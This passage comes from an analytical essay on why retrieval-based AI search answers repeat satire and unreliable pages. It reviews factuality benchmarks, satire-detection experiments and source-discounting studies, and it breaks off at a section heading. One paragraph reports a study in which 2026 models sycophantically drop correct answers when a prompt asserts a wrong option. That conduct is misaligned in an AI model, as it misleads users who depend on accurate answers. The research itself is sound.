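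*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models revise their probabilities more consistently with Bayes' theorem. But the theorem only governs how a model combines its own estimates, so a model that wrongly assigns a joke a likelihood ratio of 50 can apply it perfectly and still end up far too confident.

A test by Kim and colleagues comes closer to measuring how models judge sources. They gave two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, explanations that reached the right answer by a guess or from a vague memory. On science questions, these explanations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 67% with no evidence to 85%, about the same as with sound evidence, while its stated confidence barely changed. The model apparently took the answer without giving much weight to how the writer had reached it. This improved its score because the guesses in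 the test were always right, but it would produce a false answer if the source were a joke page.

Newer models discount hearsay, but only a little. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models new information either as something they had learned or as something "someone said". Across 15 model set-ups, the information moved the models' stated probabilities in the expected direction by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. In 13 of them, attributing it to "someone" reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points. Jhang does not judge whether that discount is large enough, because the test items have no correct probabilities to compare with. Jhang also cites experiments in which repetition reversed models' preference for institutional sources. Counting copies of a claim as independent evidence would produce this kind of mistake.

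### Whether retrieval creates a new way to fail

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Without retrieval, a model's answer depends only on the question and on parameters set during training.
2. Retrieval adds text that can contain a false claim the model would not have made on its own.
3. Search systems sometimes select such text, especially in data voids, because a page can match a query well and still be false.
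4. Models sometimes repeat the false claim even when they would otherwise have answered correctly or abstained.

It follows that some false answers happen only because of retrieval, and that a closed-book test cannot detect them.

The first two premises describe how the systems work, and the ResFrac page is a clear example of the third. Most of the dispute is about the fourth, which is an empirical claim.

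The failure is new for language models but not for search, since Google's featured snippets had also repeated the rock joke. Retrieval can still make answers more accurate, so the failure doesn't show that it does more harm than good. In *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), GPT-4o answered 46.7% of questions correctly without a document and 94.1% with an accurate one. On questions about recent news, the figure rose from 8.8% to 97.1%.

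With the values above, the illustrative formula gives an error rate of 5% plus 0.68 times u, where u is the share of searches that return unreliable evidence. If the same model gave false answers to 20% of questions without retrieval, retrieval would reduce errors as long as u was below about 22%. It would help greatly on common queries but make answers in data voids much worse.

#### Models were already trained on the same jokes

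A model may have learned the glue joke from its training data long before any search system retrieved it. If so, retrieval is only a second route to a mistake the model could already make.

A model could have learned any particular old joke in training, and the screenshots cannot rule that out. But a single comment has little influence among so many training texts. Models also recall rare facts poorly, as Asai and colleagues describe, and the same should be true of rare jokes. Retrieval, by contrast, puts the comment directly into the model's context.

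Some errors cannot have come from training. Ray's invented core update and the BBC journalist's hot-dog ranking appeared in search-based answers within about a day, far too soon for retraining. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) ruled out training in another way in *The SMeL Test*. They made up government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, then wrote documents about them. One was a short story in which a mother learns the budget of a non-existent disability institute. No model could have learned that budget in training, yet every model tested repeated figures from fiction or other untrustworthy documents in more than a third of cases.

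GRACE provides a cleaner comparison because it changes the supplied facts while keeping the model, the question and the model's closed-book answer the same. The large drop in scores with wrong facts must therefore come from those facts. Closed-book tests with satirical questions are also relevant to the objection, since they measure what a model repeats from training alone. If models often repeated jokes in these tests, that would show that training matters too, but it would not explain the answers about newly invented claims.

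#### A model that knows glue is inedible should reject the page

This is the right standard for how models should behave. Glue is so unlikely to belong in pizza sauce that a model should not repeat even a sincere recommendation to add it. If models met this standard, the fourth premise would be false for every claim they already knew to be false.

Models often have the relevant knowledge but don't use it. On GRACE questions they could answer correctly on their own, Qwen was right only 8.2% of the time after reading a wrong document, and Llama 12.0%, although the prompt allowed them to use their own knowledge. In most of the remaining cases, Llama abstained rather than repeating the false claim. When Pham Van and Tran had the models write down relevant facts from memory before answering, Qwen's accuracy rose to 67.0% and Llama's to 32.2%.

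Models are somewhat better at resisting false claims that are absurd. Wu and colleagues altered the answers in documents by different amounts and found that models resisted the more extreme changes. GPT-4o accepted a document that moved a man's birthplace from Simferopol to Sevastopol, for example, but rejected one that moved it to "Simpsonsopolis". This supports the objection for glue and rocks, and suggests that such famous cases are among the easier ones to prevent. Even so, across the whole test, GPT-4o replaced a correct answer with the document's false one about 61% of the time. The test deliberately included far more errors than ordinary searches would return.

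Later models are better at keeping a correct answer when a source contradicts it, though the improvement is uneven. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked models numerical questions, then told each model that a news site had given a different figure. When a model's first answer was right and the site's figure was wrong, GPT-5 kept its answer 92% of the time, compared with 53% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But newer models were no better at giving more weight to reliable sites, so the improvement probably came from knowing the subject rather than judging the source.

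Models from 2026 can also abandon a correct answer when the prompt supports a wrong one. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, chose multiple-choice questions that GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had answered correctly, then added a claim supporting a plausible wrong option. The models often switched to that option, and did so more readily when the prompt described the source as accurate. Claims that appeared to come from a lookup tool were particularly influential, and search results reach a model in much the same way.

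Making models less willing to change their answers can also make them reject correct information. In a related test by Shapira and colleagues, half the claims corrected a mistake and half introduced one. Opus 5 adopted the position of a supposedly trustworthy source 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, but it also rejected more of the useful corrections. A model that never changed its answers in response to sources wouldn't fall for the glue joke, but it also couldn't use search results to answer questions about yesterday's news.

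The objection is weakest where models know little. Ordinary knowledge doesn't rule out a separate time zone for Cape Breton or a core update in September 2025. Wu and colleagues found that models were more likely to adopt a document's answer when they were less confident in their own. Models also probably learned little in training about the subject of a data void. They therefore probably adopt documents' answers most often on the searches where unreliable pages are most common.

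The earlier calculation used the same adoption rate for every search, which may have made the average look like a better measure of safety than it is. If better knowledge lowers the adoption rate to 0.5 on common queries but leaves it at 0.9 in data voids, the overall error rate falls from 6.8% to 6.2%, while the rate in data voids stays at 45.8%.

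## What accuracy benchmarks measured and what they left out

Developers had many benchmarks for factual accuracy before the glue answer appeared, and they have more now. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. Some benchmarks give the model no documents, some give it one document to follow, and some give it a mixture of retrieved pages.

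Scoring one answer under each benchmark makes their differences easier to see. Suppose someone asks how many rocks to eat, and a system replies "eat at least one small rock a day" with a link to ResFrac's copy of the Onion article.

### Tests without documents

The oldest of these tests, *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), checks for false beliefs that models pick up in training. It has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception, in 38 categories including health, law and politics. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful. According to the paper, this is to be expected if models learn false answers from their training text, since larger models imitate that text better.

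OpenAI's SimpleQA tests plain recall. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) collected short questions that were hard for GPT-4 and had only one indisputable answer. A grader marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a model that abstains isn't marked wrong. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that the test has 4,326 questions and that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, answered fewer than 40% correctly.

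Google's newer FACTS suite has a similar closed-book part. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, started with questions that interest many users and kept only those with an answer in Wikipedia. They then dropped every question that any of five open models could answer without searching. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the 15 models in their main results, at 76.4% on the remaining 2,104 questions.

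Any test of this kind would mark the rock answer wrong and ignore the link. For the error formula, it helps estimate how often a model errs after setting a bad page aside, but it cannot measure the adoption rate because the test includes no page for the model to adopt.

### Satirical questions without the satire

One closed-book test comes closer to the rock answer because its questions are based on jokes. For *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) collected ironic or misleading forum posts and articles from satirical sites such as The Onion, the French Le Gorafi and the Spanish-language El Mundo Today. They generated questions from this material, reviewed them by hand, and put them to 17 models without providing the articles. Using these sources made it more likely that the jokes were in the models' training data. The satirical part contains 876 samples: 401 in French, 318 in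 English and 157 in Spanish.

Three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge each answer by majority vote. Each judge gets the question, the satirical answer and a note explaining the joke. An answer fails only if it treats the joke as true, so answers that are wrong in other ways pass. When the question presupposes something made up, such as a canine president of the United States, an answer fails if it accepts the premise. When the question is sensible and only the article's answer is a joke, such as yoga as a leading cause of death, an answer fails if it presents that joke as fact.

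One of the questions is which country plans to send elite units to secure French institutions if the far-right Rassemblement National wins the elections. The sample failing answer names Italy, describes a confidential agreement between President Macron and Prime Minister Meloni, and cites Le Monde as the source. This supports part of the objection that models were already trained on the same jokes, because a model can evidently present satire as news without retrieving anything.

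A model can fail Phare without having memorised a joke. The judges' instructions give "Buddy the Golden Retriever" as the satirical answer to the question about the canine president, but a model that answers "Harry the Labrador" also fails. That model has accepted the question's false premise and invented a dog. The score therefore combines jokes recalled from training with invented answers, and only the recalled jokes are relevant to whether training taught the model to believe satire.

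In the clearest published result, asking for brief answers made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting the satire, with a drop of up to 20%. Le Jeune and colleagues asked for a brief answer in 446 of the samples and used neutral instructions for the other 430. They suggest that a short answer leaves out the nuance or justification needed to reject a false claim. AI Overviews are also short, so the same thing may happen there, although Phare's models had no retrieved pages to summarise.

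The three models used as judges were also among the 17 tested, which could bias the results, although a majority vote and a manual check of 100 outputs in each part of the test reduce that risk. By design, the tests excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and may fail differently.

Phare's judges would fail an answer that recommended eating rocks. They would pass a model that answered "none", even if the same model would recommend eating a rock a day after reading ResFrac's page.

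### Tests of faithfulness to a document

In a faithfulness test, researchers give the model a document and check whether the answer keeps to it. For *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) had people write requests about documents from the web, such as summarising a medical study or explaining a legal ruling. The benchmark contains 860 public examples and 859 private ones, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Each prompt includes an instruction to rely only on the supplied text.

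Three language models then judge the response. Each marks it inaccurate if any informative claim lacks support in the prompt, and the final score averages their verdicts. A separate check disqualifies evasive responses, since a model could otherwise avoid errors by saying almost nothing.

The rock answer passes because it accurately repeats the page's recommendation. A model that replied "this is satire, so don't eat rocks" might get a lower mark unless the page itself made the joke clear. Jacovi and colleagues state that a model must not use outside knowledge, even when that knowledge conflicts with the document.

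They also told the prompt writers to avoid requests that required analysing tone or interpreting an author's intent. Excluding these requests makes the scoring cleaner, but readers recognise satire mostly by tone and intent.

FACTS Grounding is still a reasonable test of whether an answer is faithful to its source. If a lawyer asks for a summary of a contract, the summary should report a foolish clause as written. But the lawyer chose the contract, while someone using a search product usually has not chosen the pages behind the answer. Even in search, a faithfulness test could have caught one of the documented errors, the second glue answer, which misrepresented Business Insider's article.

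The FACTS suite also contains a search test, described below, so its results show how loosely the different abilities go together. Cheng and colleagues reported these scores, in per cent, in December 2025:

| Model | Closed-book | Search | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 69.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 73.2 | 62.1 |

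The order of the models within each column is more informative than the gap between columns, which does not measure what search adds because the columns use different questions. Claude 4.5 Opus correctly answered less than half as many closed-book questions as Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored about nine points higher on the search test. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best faithfulness score of the four models and the worst search score. A company that chose a model for its search product by closed-book accuracy or faithfulness could easily choose the wrong one.

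### Tests with retrieved pages

A retrieval benchmark is more likely to catch errors like the rock answer if it varies the quality of its sources, not only the truth of what they state.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) introduced the Retrieval-Augmented Generation Benchmark (RGB) in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They wrote 600 basic questions from recent news, half in English and half in Chinese, and retrieved pages for them through Google. They then mixed in "noisy" documents, which are on the right subject but lack the answer. For a question about the 2022 Nobel Prize in Literature, a report on the 2021 prize would count as noise. When 80% of the documents were noise, ChatGPT's accuracy in English fell from 96.3% to 76.0%. A respectable newspaper article can be noise in this sense, so the result shows how well a model finds the relevant page, not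 how well it judges sources.

Another 200 RGB questions do use false documents. Chen and colleagues selected facts that ChatGPT could already state correctly, retrieved pages about them, and replaced the correct answer in the text with a wrong one. They warned the models that the documents might contain errors. The models still tended to answer from the retrieved text rather than from what they had learned in training.

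RGB gives useful evidence about whether models adopt false claims. But its false page differs from the true one only in the altered fact, so nothing else on the page signals that it is unreliable, and a model can notice the error only by remembering the right answer. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) still chose RGB for its controlled noise and false documents.

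*CRAG* (2024) is a more realistic benchmark. For each of its 4,409 questions, Yang, Sun and colleagues stored up to 50 complete web pages from the Brave search engine. These pages presumably vary in quality, as pages on the web do. The researchers sorted the questions by subject, type, the popularity of the people or things involved and how quickly the answer changes, but the score depends only on the final answer.

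A perfect answer earns 1 point, an acceptable one 0.5, a missing one 0 and an incorrect one −1. A system that answers 60 out of 100 questions perfectly and gets the rest wrong therefore averages 0.2, while one that answers the same 60 perfectly and abstains on the rest averages 0.6. This rule is sensible for search products, because giving a user no answer about eating rocks is better than repeating the Onion's.

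CRAG also includes 525 questions with a false premise, such as one about a rap album that Taylor Swift never released. As with the rocks question, the right response is to reject the assumption. If CRAG contained the rocks question, the rock answer would score −1, but the score would not show whether the system had repeated a joke as fact, misread a serious page or made up the advice.

Yang and colleagues found in 2024 that the most advanced models reached at most 34% accuracy on a difficult set of questions, and that adding retrieval in a straightforward way raised accuracy to 44%. The best industry systems answered 63% of the questions without any invented content. These figures measure overall performance, so they cannot be used to work out how often a bad source caused an error.

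*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses questions written to bring up ambiguous, conflicting or misleading search results. It labels each question by whether the results mix correct and misleading answers or contain no correct answer. Its main set, SEAL-0, has 111 questions that several models, including GPT-4.1, failed on every one of 10 to 15 attempts. A larger set, SEAL-Hard, has 254 questions.

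Search did not always help. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, answered 22.4% of SEAL-Hard correctly without search and 11.0% when the researchers added Google results to its prompt. Its accuracy fell from 35.6% to 14.8% on questions about events before 2024 but rose from zero to 5.4% on questions about 2025. The search results apparently helped the model with a few recent facts but more often led it away from answers it would have gotten right. GPT-5 improved from 15.3% to 43.2% on SEAL-0 with its built-in search, though Pham and colleagues caution that later models such as GPT-5 may have had access to the published questions.

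SealQA's labels describe how useful the search results are, but not why a page is misleading. It could be a joke, an old article or a page about someone with a similar name. The low scores also have causes other than misleading pages. GPT-4.1 got only 48.0% of questions right when it was given just a page that supported the correct answer, so even perfect source judgement would have left it wrong on about half. Five human researchers with unlimited use of Google averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50 questions.

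The search part of FACTS uses live results from Brave, but its questions are unlikely to lead into a data void. Cheng and colleagues generated 1,556 of the 1,884 questions from Wikipedia or Google's own database of facts. Three people had to agree that each answer was correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years. These choices make grading fair, but they also mean that most questions have an answer in at least one well-maintained source. A system that mostly trusts Wikipedia could therefore do well without judging whether a forum comment is reliable.

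A retrieval test built entirely on vetted documents would never produce the advice to eat rocks, because that advice came from The Onion, which no one would include in such a collection. The test therefore couldn't show whether a model would treat satire as fact.

### Correct answers from bad pages

Ahdritz and Kleiman, who built the SMeL Test described earlier, also criticize retrieval benchmarks more broadly because they usually count an answer as correct if it matches the reference answer, wherever the model got it. Suppose two systems give the right boiling point for a chemical, one from a reference handbook and the other from an anonymous post that happens to be right. Both get the same score, although the second system may repeat an error the next time it relies on an anonymous post.

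Such scoring can even favour a system that repeats whatever it retrieves. Imagine 100 questions for which the only retrieved page is an anonymous post, and 80 of the posts are right. A system that repeats every post scores 80% on accuracy, and one that always abstains scores zero. CRAG's penalties for wrong answers narrow the gap, but the first system still scores 0.6 and the second 0. That ranking may be right for questions about dishwashers but is probably wrong for questions about drug doses, and the score doesn't reflect this difference because it ignores both the source and the stakes.

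Ahdritz and Kleiman acknowledge that a few benchmarks, including RGB, require models to reject retrieved claims. They object that those tests rely on claims that contradict the model's training data, whereas people use retrieval mainly for information that data is not expected to contain.

### Benchmarks that rate the source

Some benchmarks address this gap. *AuthorityBench* (2026) describes how research on using language models to grade retrieved documents shifted from judging relevance to judging usefulness, while other research treated the source's credibility as a separate signal. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reverses RGB's design. It gives models conflicting but equally plausible claims and varies their sources, which include newspapers, governments and social media. Since neither claim is more believable, a consistent preference must come from the source.

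In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) rate the pages that real systems cite. They put 100 queries to 12 systems, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Perplexity and ordinary Google Search, and collected 3,996 sources. A language model scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight measures, among them relevance, factual accuracy, neutrality, and whether the page has an accountable author and owner. GPT-5 scored highest overall and led on six of the eight measures. Perplexity's Sonar Pro scored lowest for neutrality, at 3.62 against GPT-5's 4.55.

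The researchers also found that a DeepSeek model without reasoning did better with a high-quality search tool than a DeepSeek reasoning model did with a weaker one. If that holds more widely, a company might prevent more bad answers by improving its search results than by using a more capable model.

The ratings of the 3,996 sources are somewhat uncertain because they came from an automatic scorer checked against only 45 pages, which two graduate students graded. The researchers apparently used those same pages both to tune the scorer and to measure its error, which averaged 0.37 points for factual accuracy and 0.91 for how up to date a page was. One of the researchers is affiliated with GenseeAI, whose search tool came third.

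SourceBench would penalise the ResFrac page somewhat, though perhaps not enough. The page answers the question directly and belongs to an identifiable company, so it might score 5 for relevance and 5 for ownership. If the scorer recognised that the advice to eat rocks was a joke, the page would score 1 for factual accuracy. With a 3 on each of the other five measures, its average would be a middling 3.25.

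In SourceBench, Jin and colleagues don't score the answer itself, because other benchmarks already do. They rate only the pages that a model cites in its final answer. For Gemini's answer about Elon Musk, SourceBench would therefore have rated The Telegraph and missed the comedy segment.

The table compares how each kind of test would treat the rock answer and what its scores can reveal.

| Test | Result for the rock answer | What the scores can reveal |
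|---|---|---|
| Closed-book (TruthfulQA, SimpleQA, Phare) | Fails | False claims a model makes from training alone |
| Faithfulness (FACTS Grounding) | Passes | Misreadings and unsupported additions |
| Altered documents (RGB) | Does not arise | Whether a page overrides what the model knows |
| Web results (CRAG, SealQA, FACTS Search) | Fails, if the test includes the question | Total errors, whatever their cause |
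| Ratings of cited pages (SourceBench) | No score for the answer; low accuracy for the page | How often systems cite poor pages |

### Google's tests before launch

Developers also tested their systems in ways other than benchmarks. In its post about the glue and rock answers, Google wrote that it had tested AI Overviews extensively before launch by evaluating samples of typical user queries, running the feature on a proportion of live search traffic, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. These tests used real queries and real search results, so the criticism that benchmarks rely on vetted documents does not apply to them.

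A sample of typical queries gives a good estimate of how often ordinary users get a bad answer, but it can easily miss rare failures. Suppose, for illustration, that one search in 100,000 produces an answer that repeats a joke as advice, or 10,000 such answers in a billion searches. A random sample of 10,000 searches would have about a 10% chance of containing one. To have a 95% chance of finding one, Google would need to check about 300,000 answers.

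A sample of queries would almost certainly have missed the one about rocks, which hardly anyone had asked before. It would surely include cooking questions, but people can ask about slippery cheese in hundreds of ways, and only some wordings may bring up the joke.

Evaluators also have to recognise the errors in the sample they check. Google did not explain in its post how its evaluators judged answers. An evaluator who only compared the rock answer with the linked page would have found that the two agreed. Most people would still reject advice to eat a rock every day, but they would need more than the linked page to reject a plausible claim about a September core update.

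Red-teaming can find rare failures because the testers choose the queries, but its success depends on what they think to try. The post does not describe what Google's testers tried. A tester looking for dangerous or offensive answers might never ask an innocent question about pizza. Google conceded that there is "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature".

A developer could also sample more heavily where failures are likely, for example from queries whose top results are mostly forum threads or humour, or include very few independent pages. If all the failures in the example came from one-thousandth of searches, and the developer could identify those searches, one in 100 answers to them would be bad. Checking about 300 of those answers would then give the same 95% chance of finding a failure as checking 300,000 random ones. But the developer would have to know in advance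 which features mark the risky queries, and a satirical article on a geological company's website might not have shown any of them.

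## Experiments on whether models recognise satire

Most satirical articles give readers several signs that they are jokes. The publisher is the easiest sign, because anyone who knows The Onion expects a joke. Many satirical sites also carry a disclaimer, as Poulsen, Bond and Garrett (2023) note in *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news*. A publication date of 1 April is another sign.

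The text itself can contain signs that it is satire. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2020) describes satirical news as invented content that mimics real news and sometimes combines unrelated subjects for surprise. The mimicry amuses readers who already know the article is a joke but makes it look genuine to everyone else. According to Poulsen and colleagues, people who haven't followed the events behind a satirical story are unlikely to notice where it departs from them. Written satire also has fewer signals of humour than a video with a laughing audience.

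### How the rocks and roundabouts stories lost their signs

The rocks article had lost nearly all these signs by the time it reached Google's answer. ResFrac's copy replaced The Onion's name with a company's, although it linked to the original with the words "Read the full article". A system that extracts plain text would keep those words but lose the link's address. The most absurd detail, the Americans who went to hospital after trying to eat boulders, comes at the end, so a passage cut from the middle would leave it out. *Satirical News Detection and Analysis using Attention Mechanism and Linguistic Features* (2017) points out that the amount of satire varies between paragraphs of the same article, so this is a general problem with cutting passages from satire.

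The overview that Gruber recorded had lost even the comic style. It recommended rocks for minerals and vitamins "important for digestive health", wording that could come from a health leaflet. The only remaining sign of the joke was that people don't eat rocks, and a reader or a model needed that background knowledge to recognise it. In May 2024 ResFrac added a note below the article welcoming its "AI visitors" and thanking The Onion, so the page's text now shows that the article is a joke.

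The roundabouts story had fewer signs of being a joke to begin with. Cwmbran Life's *Four roundabouts in Cwmbran* (2020) gives Milton Keynes 130 roundabouts in 89 square kilometres (1.46 per square kilometre) and Cwmbran 33 in 12 (2.75). The arithmetic is correct and the figures are believable. Perhaps the only hint in the opening is that the resident who calculated the densities lives at an address called The Circle, and readers otherwise had to notice the date.

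The American news agency UPI ran the story as real on the same day. Its article, *Welsh town captured Guinness record for traffic roundabouts* (Hooper, 2020), calls the resident "a Welsh man" and leaves out the address. AOL published *This Welsh town reportedly has the world's highest concentration of roundabouts* (2020) on 2 April, when the date was no longer a clue that the story was a joke. The label that Ben Black added to his own page did not change either copy.

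AOL's headline is also almost identical to the BBC's description of the claim in the 2025 overview, and both include the word "reportedly". The overview may therefore have drawn on a copy.

Fewer readers also know the background to a joke as it ages. The Onion's joke about the CIA's black highlighters was 19 years old when The A.V. Club reported that an AI overview had repeated it. The joke relies on readers knowing that intelligence agencies black out parts of the documents they release, and the overview's one-word answer, "black", left out that context.

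Three abilities could help a model deal with satirical pages: labelling a text as satire when asked, explaining what it mocks and how, and leaving its claims out of an answer when nobody has mentioned satire. Search products need the last of these, but nearly all the experiments test labelling or explaining.

### Labelling satire when asked

Much of the research on labelling involves training a detector, a program that learns from examples to separate satire from real news. The examples usually come from only a few websites, so the detector may learn to recognise the sites instead of the satire.

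*Detecting Satire in the News with Machine Learning* (Stöckl, 2018) tested whether a detector was recognising satire or only the publisher. Stöckl collected 63,868 German-language articles from three news sites and four satirical ones, and deleted publishers' marks, authors' names and some footers. After training on 80% of the articles, the detector missed only 42 of the 882 satirical articles in the rest. But the same method also identified an article's publisher 98.4% of the time, so the detector could have scored well by recognising publishers. When Stöckl kept one satirical site and one newspaper out of the training, the detector missed a quarter of the satirical articles from the unfamiliar site.

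Ionescu and Chifu (2021), in *FreSaDa*, got a much better result in French. They trained a detector on one satirical and one regular site and tested it on a different pair, where it classified 96.5% of full articles correctly. They concluded that detecting satire in full articles is not very difficult. However, their collection contained only two satirical sites, and the detector may have done well simply because the two were written in similar ways.

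The Romanian results were much worse. Rogoz, Găman and Ionescu (2021) gathered 55,608 articles for *SaRoCo* and used different publishers for training and testing. Their better detector reached 82.4% accuracy on one group of unfamiliar publishers and 73.0% on another, where it missed nearly half the satire. They had replaced the names of people, places and organisations with a neutral marker, which removed clues that the French detector could apparently still use.

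The table gives each detector's accuracy on full articles in its final test. The last column shows the score a detector would get by labelling every article from the unfamiliar publishers as real news.

| Detector | Familiar publishers | Unfamiliar publishers | Calling everything real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stöckl, German | 99.6% | 88.2% | 74.8% |
| Ionescu and Chifu, French | Not tested | 96.5% | 50.0% |
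| Rogoz and colleagues, Romanian | Not tested | 73.0% | 51.0% |

All three detectors had therefore learned something that carried over to new sites, though not necessarily the humour. Rogoz and colleagues found that the simpler of their two detectors associated slang, insults and popular sayings with satire, and statistics, legal terms and political vocabulary with real news. It seemed to pick up these obvious clues more than irony or exaggeration. A detector like this might catch a rude political parody but miss the roundabouts story, which is polite and full of figures.

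Human readers also make mistakes. Rogoz and colleagues gave ten ordinary Romanian news readers 100 satirical and 100 real headlines, again without names. On average the readers got 87% right, against 68% for the better detector. They caught 80% of the satirical headlines and mistook 5% of the real ones for satire. Some satirical headlines are easy to recognise, such as one about a church launching flavoured holy water. Another, about ten harsh restrictions being planned in secret, could appear in a tabloid.

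Even with the readers' low rate of false alarms, a search engine that dropped every page flagged as satire would lose far more sincere pages than satirical ones, because most web pages are not satire. If 100 pages in every 100,000 were satire, a filter with the readers' error rates would catch 80 of them but also flag about 5,000 sincere pages. A filter with the error rates of Stöckl's detector on unfamiliar publishers would catch 75 and flag about 7,300 sincere pages.

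Those detectors are old, and modern language models can attempt the task without special training. Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, asked models to label single Romanian sentences as satirical or factual, again with names removed. They scored the answers by macro-F1, which gives the two categories equal weight. Out of 100, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini scored 71.3, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B scored 70.2 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Luna scored 68.1. Training Gemma on labelled examples raised its score to 78.3, though some of that gain could again come from learning features specific to particular sites.

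Older models tended to see satire everywhere. Gemma 3 27B, for example, labelled 76% of the factual sentences as satire.

Smădu and colleagues tested OpenAI's largest models only on sentences with words from another language mixed in. GPT-5 scored 61.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3. These scores are weak evidence of how well the models recognise satire in ordinary text, because the test consisted of 391 variants of at most 50 original sentences.

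A single sentence without names is also harder to judge than most search results, which usually give a model a longer passage, often with the page's title and address. The models' scores can't be compared with the 87% that human readers achieved on headlines, because a headline often contains the whole joke, while a sentence from the middle of an article may only set it up. A fair comparison would need people and current models to judge the same passages from unfamiliar publishers.

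### Explaining the joke

Explaining satire takes more knowledge than labelling it, because the model has to identify the real event or habit behind the invented story. Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026), in *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, tested models' explanations of satire using 500 articles from The Onion and 500 from The Betoota Advocate, an Australian satirical site. They used four small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They also tested two more capable models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 of the Betoota articles.

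The prompt told each model that it was analysing satire, so the experiment did not test whether models recognise satire without being told. Each model could run up to four rounds of web searches and see the top three results from each. It then had to describe the real event, person or phenomenon that the article mocked and explain the satire. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored both the description and the explanation from 1 to 5.

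With a plain prompt, the small models averaged between 1.7 and 2.3 for identifying the target and between 1.9 and 2.9 for the explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.48 for the target and 4.98 for the explanation. Judging by Gemini's scores, the more capable models can explain an article well when it has been identified as satire.

The researchers also tried a prompt based on the literary idea of an unreliable narrator. They asked the model to separate what the narrator says seriously from what the writer thinks. This improved the small models' explanations in nearly every comparison. But a prompt with the same steps and without the literary vocabulary did better still in seven of eight tests, so the benefit probably came from breaking the task into parts.

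The small models' mistakes are more relevant to search than their average scores. Roughly half the descriptions of the target got the lowest score, often because the model restated the article's invented characters and events as fact. One Betoota article was about a woman who stops scrolling on her phone to announce that she will read 20 books this year. A model explained the joke well enough to score 5, yet it described the fictional woman as a real influencer with 38,000 followers and a job in recruitment. A model also accepted another article's premise that Canada was a struggling underdog at the Winter Olympics, and still scored 4 for its explanation.

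These models had been told that the articles were satire, so recognising satire was not enough to stop them from treating the articles' contents as real. The prompt may have encouraged the error by asking for a factual description that named the actual people, dates or events involved, since an article about a common habit has no actual people to name. The worst-affected models were also small and, by late 2026, fairly old.

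The experiment offers some support for the idea that models need background knowledge to understand satire. Every small model was better at identifying the type of narrator in The Onion's articles than in Betoota's. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, was correct 74% of the time for The Onion and 46% for Betoota. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models may be more familiar with American satire, but they compared only one site from each country, so differences in style or subject could also explain the gap.

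The experiment also did not show whether web search supplies the missing knowledge. The researchers ran no version with search turned off, and the two GPT models mostly answered without using it.

Gemini's scores may also be unreliable, because it had no verified answers to compare the responses with. Three of the researchers scored 50 of Llama's responses. Their average scores correlated with Gemini's, but the researchers agreed well with one another only about the target, and poorly about the quality of the explanations.

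### Leaving the joke out of an answer

None of these experiments put a satirical article among ordinary search results and then asked the model an ordinary question. Asking a model to choose between "satire" and "factual" alerts it that the text may be a joke. A question about how many rocks to eat contains no such hint, so a model may do worse in a search product than its labelling score suggests.

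In Phare, Le Jeune and colleagues used satirical questions that test whether models repeat jokes without a warning, but the models had no article to read and answered from training alone. Ahdritz and Kleiman gave models documents, including a short story, and the models often repeated the story's invented figures. However, a short story is openly fiction and does not imitate a news report.

Surveys analysed by Poulsen and colleagues provide a rough human comparison. In them, 480 Americans judged false political claims that had circulated widely on Facebook in 2019, including 48 from satire. Respondents saw each claim as a plain statement, without its source or joke, much as a reader of an AI Overview would. On average, 7% called a satirical claim "definitely true", compared with 9% for other falsehoods. The figure for individual satirical claims ranged from under 3% to about 16%.

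Some of those answers were probably insincere. In a similar survey by the same researchers, an average of 4% of respondents said that claims the researchers had made up were "definitely true". But counting only "definitely true" answers leaves out people who thought a claim was probably true.

Comparing that 7% with a model's adoption rate would be unfair, because many respondents may never have seen the original satire, whereas a search-based system is given the page's text. A better test would give people and models the same passage and the same everyday question, then ask them separately whether the passage was satire. Researchers could restore the publisher's name, the date or the absurd ending one at a time to see which signs made a difference. If a model correctly labelled the rocks article as satire but still recommended eating a rock a day, better satire detection would not fix the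 answer.

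## Experiments on whether models discount unreliable sources

Search-based answers should discount pages such as satire, fiction, anonymous posts and unsigned rants. A model can often recognise the last three from the name of the site, without having to detect humour. To test whether models discount such pages, several research teams have supplied text from reliable and unreliable sources and recorded which claims appear in the models' answers.

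### An encyclopaedia, a forum and a short story

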